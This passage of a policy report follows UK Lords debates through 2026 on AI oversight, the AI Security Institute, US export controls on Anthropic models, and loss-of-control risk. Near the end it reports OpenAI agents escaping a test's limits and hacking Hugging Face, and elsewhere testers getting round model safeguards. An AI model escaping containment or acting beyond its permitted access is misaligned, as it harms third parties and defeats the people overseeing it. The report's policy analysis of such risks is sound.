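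The objection is that competition makes loss of control more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time to solve alignment, draw money away from safety research and make it harder for rivals to cooperate. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating, because superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it.

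*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The results suggest that even people who understand a risk may take it to catch up, though a simplified game cannot show how governments would behave.

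These arguments mainly concern a race between great powers to build superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd's programme consisted of investment in start-ups, five zones for data centres, more computing power for research, and training in digital skills. None of that puts Britain in the race, so the charge that her policy would speed it up is weak. Critics have a stronger case on passive loss of control. Businesses under pressure to compete may hand over more work to AI than they can supervise, and she was encouraging them to adopt it.

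Minutes before making this claim, she had told the House that AI would "have impacts across borders". If people lost control of a powerful system in another country, a strong British AI industry would not necessarily protect people in Britain. Influence over the foreign developer might protect them, and the Institute's testing gives Britain some influence. That is a reason to fund the Institute and keep companies willing to work with it, but it does not show that competitiveness in general is what keeps the country safest.

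### Autonomous agents and developers' own rules

Businesses were already using autonomous AI systems, known as agents. Lord Taylor of Warwick's *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026* (2026) lists two questions he tabled on 9 February. In one, HL14454, he asked what assessment the government had made of the risks when businesses deploy agents, "in particular for governance, security and data protection".

Baroness Lloyd answered on 23 February that the more complex and sensitive the tasks people delegate to AI, "the more thoughtful we must be" about deploying it. In the answer, published on Parallel Parliament, she described steps to develop a market in AI assurance, in which independent firms check whether systems work as they should. The steps included an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium of experts. She added that the Institute was studying the new risks. She gave no assessment and did not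 mention data protection, although the question raised it and she had cited data protection law in several earlier answers.

Lord Taylor's other question was how safety frameworks would remain effective as AI became more autonomous. Baroness Lloyd replied on 24 February that "Safety frameworks are developers' own risk management policies" and that developers would need to adapt them (Parallel Parliament). She also said the Institute had found many weaknesses that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before releasing their models. She did not say what would happen if a company failed to update its framework.

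### The International Network

In January she had twice answered calls for international action by citing the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became co-ordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) described the change as part of a wider trend. The UK's institute had removed "safety" from its name ten months earlier.

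Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the Network brought together ten countries. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US) and the European Union. China, one of the two countries at the centre of fears about a race, is not a member.

The Network works on how to test AI, and the co-ordinator's task for 2026 was to turn members' shared experience into detailed guidance. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed in San Diego that testers should define the purpose of a test, explain their methods so that others can repeat it, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures. Members had not settled how much to disclose about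 dangerous abilities, or whether every test should rest on a theory of how an ability could lead to harm. They completed their first guidance document around a meeting in Seoul later in 2026 and planned to look at agents next, according to the Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Common methods would help any future treaty, because governments cannot enforce a limit they cannot measure. But the Network sets no limits, and it was not designed to get countries to agree on what nobody should build, as Lord Hunt had asked. Its members also have different priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that South Korea's institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concentrates on risks such as cyber-attacks and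 chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says its aims include promoting innovation and American values.

The government has sometimes asked for more from international agreements. Lord Clement-Jones complained on 29 January that Britain had not signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Baroness Lloyd did not respond, but another minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), had told Lord Effingham in a letter that Britain did not sign because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Those are reasons to want a stronger text, and Baroness Lloyd could have used them to say what kind of agreement Britain would support.

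Her two written answers in March, both recorded by Parallel Parliament, listed Britain's partnerships. On 17 March she mentioned AI and computing agreements with Canada, France and the Netherlands, and the UK's role as secretariat to the International AI Safety Report. Two days later she answered HL15213, in which Lord Taylor had asked how the government was strengthening the "capacity, resources and global partnerships" of the AI Security Institute. She said it had agreements with CAISI, Singapore's institute and others, and shared information particularly closely with Britain's security partners. She added that other countries had created similar bodies "in UK AISI's image". She answered only the part of the question about partnerships and did not mention money or staff. In May the Institute made an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and work together on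 testing methods.

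## June to December 2026: the Mythos and Fable models, and calls to give the Institute legal powers

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a significant step up in cyber ability. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned British business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming capable of work that "previously required rare expertise", such as finding weaknesses. Peers could now ask Baroness Lloyd about a particular model, and they increasingly asked who could stop a company from releasing one like it.

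### Lord Tarassenko's bill

Lord Holmes opened a short debate on 4 June on the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). Lord Tarassenko devoted his two-minute speech to the Institute. He said it was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, but that if a British government in three years' time shared President Trump's view of AI governance, it could repurpose the Institute or close it "overnight".

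He had proposed a private member's bill (one from a parliamentarian who is not a minister) to make the Institute an independent statutory body, but it had not won a place in the ballot. The bill would have tasked the Institute with testing advanced systems before and after release and advising the government and Parliament. He described the bill as protecting the Institute from ministers without giving it a veto over companies.

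He did see a larger role for the Institute later. He said Anthropic put the chance of recursive self-improvement (AI designing better AI, which then does the same) by 2028 at more than 50%. An independent Institute could then advise on whether AI designed by AI was safe to use or should be banned in Britain. Ministers could act on the advice through "Henry VIII powers", which let them change Acts of Parliament by regulation.

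Baroness Lloyd said she "heartily" agreed with Lord Tarassenko and two Conservatives who had praised the Institute. She called it world-leading, said it had tested over 30 models (the figure she had given in November) and promised it the funding it needed "through the spending review". She did not mention Lord Tarassenko's bill or the government's January 2025 commitment to put the Institute on a statutory footing. Funding does not address his concern, because a later government could withdraw it as easily as it could close the Institute.

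Peers drew opposite lessons from Mythos. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said that Anthropic had voluntarily referred the model to the Institute, which showed that companies had a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. He feared that regulation would favour large firms that could afford compliance departments. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, from Labour, pointed out that Anthropic had also chosen not to release the model to the public, and that "a more blindly profit-driven company" might choose differently. Both were right about Anthropic, but one company's good conduct is weak evidence of how others will behave, so Lord Watson's point is more relevant to whether a legal backstop is needed.

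Two peers asked Baroness Lloyd to follow the United States, though they disagreed about what it had done. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden (Labour) said an executive order issued that week compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review. Lord Taylor of Warwick (non-affiliated) described the American measure as a voluntary clearing house and wanted a compulsory British one. Baroness Lloyd took up neither request.

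Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposed a single AI regulator, then asked her why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate. She defended the present policy by saying that AI has many applications and that regulators understand their sectors. The same argument could have been made in 2024, when Labour promised binding rules, and she did not say what had changed since.

Lord Holmes asked about consistency and about what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Baroness Lloyd answered only the first part, saying that consistency was not always the most important principle, since an energy regulator, for instance, might also have to think about decarbonisation. Earlier in the debate she had said that the government wrote to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Those letters would not cover a field that has no regulator.

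### How Washington cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Eight days after the debate, the US government issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Anthropic had launched Fable 5, which one peer described as Mythos "with guardrails", only three days earlier.

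The Commerce Department restricted the models under export control law in a letter dated 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

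Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter, so what is known of its reasons comes mostly from Anthropic. The company indicated that officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

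Anthropic also objected to the principle. In a statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, it said that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This objection has some merit, because the Institute's testers had got round the safeguards of every system they examined, and a rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would have blocked all of those systems.

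The Commerce Department later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

### The question of 16 June

Both models were still unavailable when the Lords took an oral question on AI and national security on 16 June. The Westminster Brief transcript omits the speakers' names, but the minister was evidently Baroness Lloyd, who answered for the science department on 4 and 23 June.

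She began by saying that no government took the sovereignty and security of AI more seriously. She said the Institute was among the few bodies to receive the two models before launch, which had let it look for risks early. She also cited £1.6 billion for British AI, with £500 million for investment in companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan.

A baroness replied that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act, and that the White House had gone from no regulation "to 100% control". She asked whether the Institute would develop red lines for AI systems used in Britain, whether ministers would put them in the promised AI bill, and whether dependence on US companies was a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd said that developers respected the Institute, which was why it got early access, and that it was looking closely at alignment. She also described the hardware plan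 and the government's work with regulators. She did not address the red lines, so she neither confirmed nor corrected Lord Leong's statement in February that the Institute already had them.

Another peer defended the Americans, saying they had found security flaws and used the legislation they had. He wanted an assurance that the Institute could work closely with its US counterparts. Baroness Lloyd confirmed that the Institute had tested both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and said the government was in touch with the US government. She added that the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the US. That was true, though the order covered only foreign nationals and Anthropic had cut off access for everyone.

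A peer then said that the Institute had found ways round the safeguards of both models before launch, some of which might have exposed dangerous information, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless". The peer asked whether the Minister would accept that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" at this level of ability, and give the Institute a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

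Baroness Lloyd did not dispute the account. She repeated that the Institute had tested the models and said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators. She said "many of the basic mitigants" would generally make such models less effective as weapons. On the power itself, she said the government would continue to support sector regulators, who were "best placed" to know the risks and how to reduce them.

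Later a peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the weakness, and whether the US would lift its export controls once the company had done so. Baroness Lloyd said that the Institute gave developers feedback and published its findings, but did not say whether anyone had asked Anthropic about the fix. She said that US export decisions were not for her to discuss.

Peers spent much of the remaining time on sovereignty. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan Turing Institute, said it could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. Baroness Lloyd promised to take the idea to the department and to share her reply with the whole House. When Lord Clement-Jones asked her to define sovereign AI, she said it meant leverage over key parts of the supply chain, "technologies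 that no one else can live without". Such leverage might in time discourage another country from cutting Britain off, but it could not have restored Fable 5 that week.

### Could a sector regulator stop a launch?

Some regulators could block a particular product. The medicines regulator can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, and the Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power to halt ChatGPT there for several weeks in 2023. Ofcom can fine an online service that breaches its duties on illegal content and can ask a court to restrict access to the service.

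Each of these powers depends on a particular kind of breach, and none lets a regulator hold back a general-purpose model because it is too good at breaking into computers or could help someone make a biological weapon. In his February evidence, published by UK Parliament, Narayan came closest to filling this gap when he said that the Institute's contact with Ofcom was meant to get Ofcom's functions "appropriately deployed upstream", meaning earlier in a product's life. But Ofcom's duties concern what services show to users, so applying them earlier would not give it a power over cyber-attacks. Baroness Lloyd's reply therefore does not answer the question about stopping launches.

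It is a better answer to the question of how to limit the harm once a model is out. A financial regulator can make banks patch their systems, and a bank that has done so is harder to attack by any means. Such defences also work against models outside British jurisdiction. On 4 June, Lord Rees of Ludlow had made the related point that building an atom bomb requires large, conspicuous facilities, whereas cyber criminals and the developers of rogue viruses are harder to control.

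Because Anthropic is an American company, a British power to delay launches might keep Fable 5 from British customers while leaving it available to attackers elsewhere. Parliament would also have to decide how serious a weakness must be to justify a delay. Baroness Lloyd could have raised either difficulty. Both are reasons to design the power carefully, but they do not make sector regulators a substitute for it.

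### A treaty without a date, and gaps without a test

On 23 June the Lords discussed global governance. Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Britain had signed it nearly two years before but would not be bound by it until ratification. He quoted the government's statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" on ratification and asked whether Britain would now champion binding international obligations.

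Baroness Lloyd gave no date. According to Westminster Brief, she said the convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and left states broad discretion over how to apply it, "including sector-led regulation". If the treaty requires so little of Britain, it is hard to see why ratifying it should take so long. Her description is also difficult to reconcile with the statement Lord Clement-Jones had quoted, because a treaty that fits existing policy would not require the government to enhance anything. On 4 June she had listed the convention among the initiatives Britain had led.

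Lord Markham raised the American restriction that day and asked what ministers had discussed with other countries to secure reliable access to important AI. Baroness Lloyd spoke about British hardware and investment and mentioned no discussions. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, from Labour, doubted that any agreement was possible without China and the United States, and said that the Americans preferred to lead the world than to regulate AI. She replied by talking about the growth zones, computing power and the sovereign AI fund.

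Three weeks later, on 16 July, a peer told Baroness Lloyd that the Institute had no powers "to compel companies to engage", and asked when regulation would come. The Westminster Brief transcript again leaves out names. She did not contest the description. "We will legislate where we need to," she said, and gave the Online Safety Act as an example. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain would copy Australia, which he said was adopting mandatory standards for AI. She replied by talking about skills, infrastructure and the many uses of AI in schools and medicine. A viscount asked whether the new Prime Minister knew of and supported the sector-based approach, and she did not answer that part of his question.

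Lord Holmes, identifiable from the interests he declared, closed by arguing that regulating sector by sector would leave gaps in accountability. Baroness Lloyd replied that the government would always look for regulatory or legislative gaps, "and we will act if we need to". She went a little further than in her earlier answers by admitting that gaps are possible. But peers had spent six weeks describing one, the release of a dangerous general-purpose model, and she never said whether she considered that a gap or what she would consider one.

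### Her new post and the cyber bill

In July Baroness Lloyd became Minister for Space, Cyber and Regulatory Reform. Kanishka Narayan kept responsibility for AI and was promoted. He now attends Cabinet and divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Institute also moved to the Cabinet Office, although its web pages still listed it under the old science department on 30 November.

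The change left Baroness Lloyd with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its second reading in the Lords on 14 July. The Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and applies them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. It also requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In Grand Committee, where peers go through a bill in detail, some peers tried to extend it to AI developers. By 2 September she had rejected their amendments.

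Her speech of 4 June suggests why she refused. She said the Bill takes an "all-hazards" approach, which requires organisations to manage cyber, physical and operational risks "instead of specifying particular risks of technologies". A water company must therefore protect itself whether or not its attacker uses AI, and Parliament need not amend the law for each new model. There was also a practical concern, as the viscount had called the Bill an extremely significant expansion of regulators' powers and workload on 16 July. She had answered that regulators would be able to recover more of their costs through fees.

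The approach makes sense for the organisations it covers, but it puts the whole duty on the possible victims rather than on the company whose model makes the attack easier. Lord Watson had objected to this on 4 June, when he said that models like Mythos had exposed serious risks "at the point of development".

The Bill had still not become law at the end of November, when a cyber-attack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. The government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the Bill should cover government services. Nobody has yet established how the attackers got in, so Baroness Lloyd's claim about basic defences may still be correct, but that would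 mean a large department may have lacked those defences.

### Doubts about voluntary access

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about voluntary access on 4 September. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), concerned a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient", what reporting rules applied and whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

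The incident weakens the case for point-of-use regulation, because the harm occurred while the developer was still testing. The power to delay launches that the peer had proposed on 16 June would not address accidents before launch either. Rules for the period before launch would have to cover how companies run and contain their models internally, and require them to report what goes wrong.

In June, Lord Harper had cited praise for the Institute from Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI, whom Harper called apolitical. By September, Anthropic had appointed Clifford to a global lobbying role. In her letter, Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest between that role and his post as chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford's opinion of the Institute may be sound, but he is no longer a disinterested outsider.

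By then ministers were leaving more options open. Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Baroness Lloyd had pointed peers to sector regulators and promised to act if necessary. In October Ros Taylor reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that the Institute kept Britain in touch with the US and China but was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. The Institute needs companies' goodwill to get access to their models, but the more it finds, the stronger the argument for rules that those companies may not welcome.

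### The letter of 29 November

The Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November, and he had the letter published the next day. In a passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

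The directors were concerned partly because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They thought that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". By their figures, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five. Woollacott (2026) reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

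In January Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the Institute was tracking abilities that might strain human control. Ten months later its directors warned the Prime Minister that control might not keep up. Their uncertainty matters because a trend in the length of cyber tasks does not establish that anyone will lose control of a system. The statement about safety techniques is harder to dismiss because it depends only on the present lack of evidence that the techniques will work, not on a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

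Burnham spoke of "a dangerous tipping point" and proposed four international guardrails. They are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

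The demand for independent checks comes closest to what peers had asked of Baroness Lloyd in June. In the UK, however, such checks still depend on companies' consent. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had "asked" AI companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, but it announced no penalty for companies that decline.
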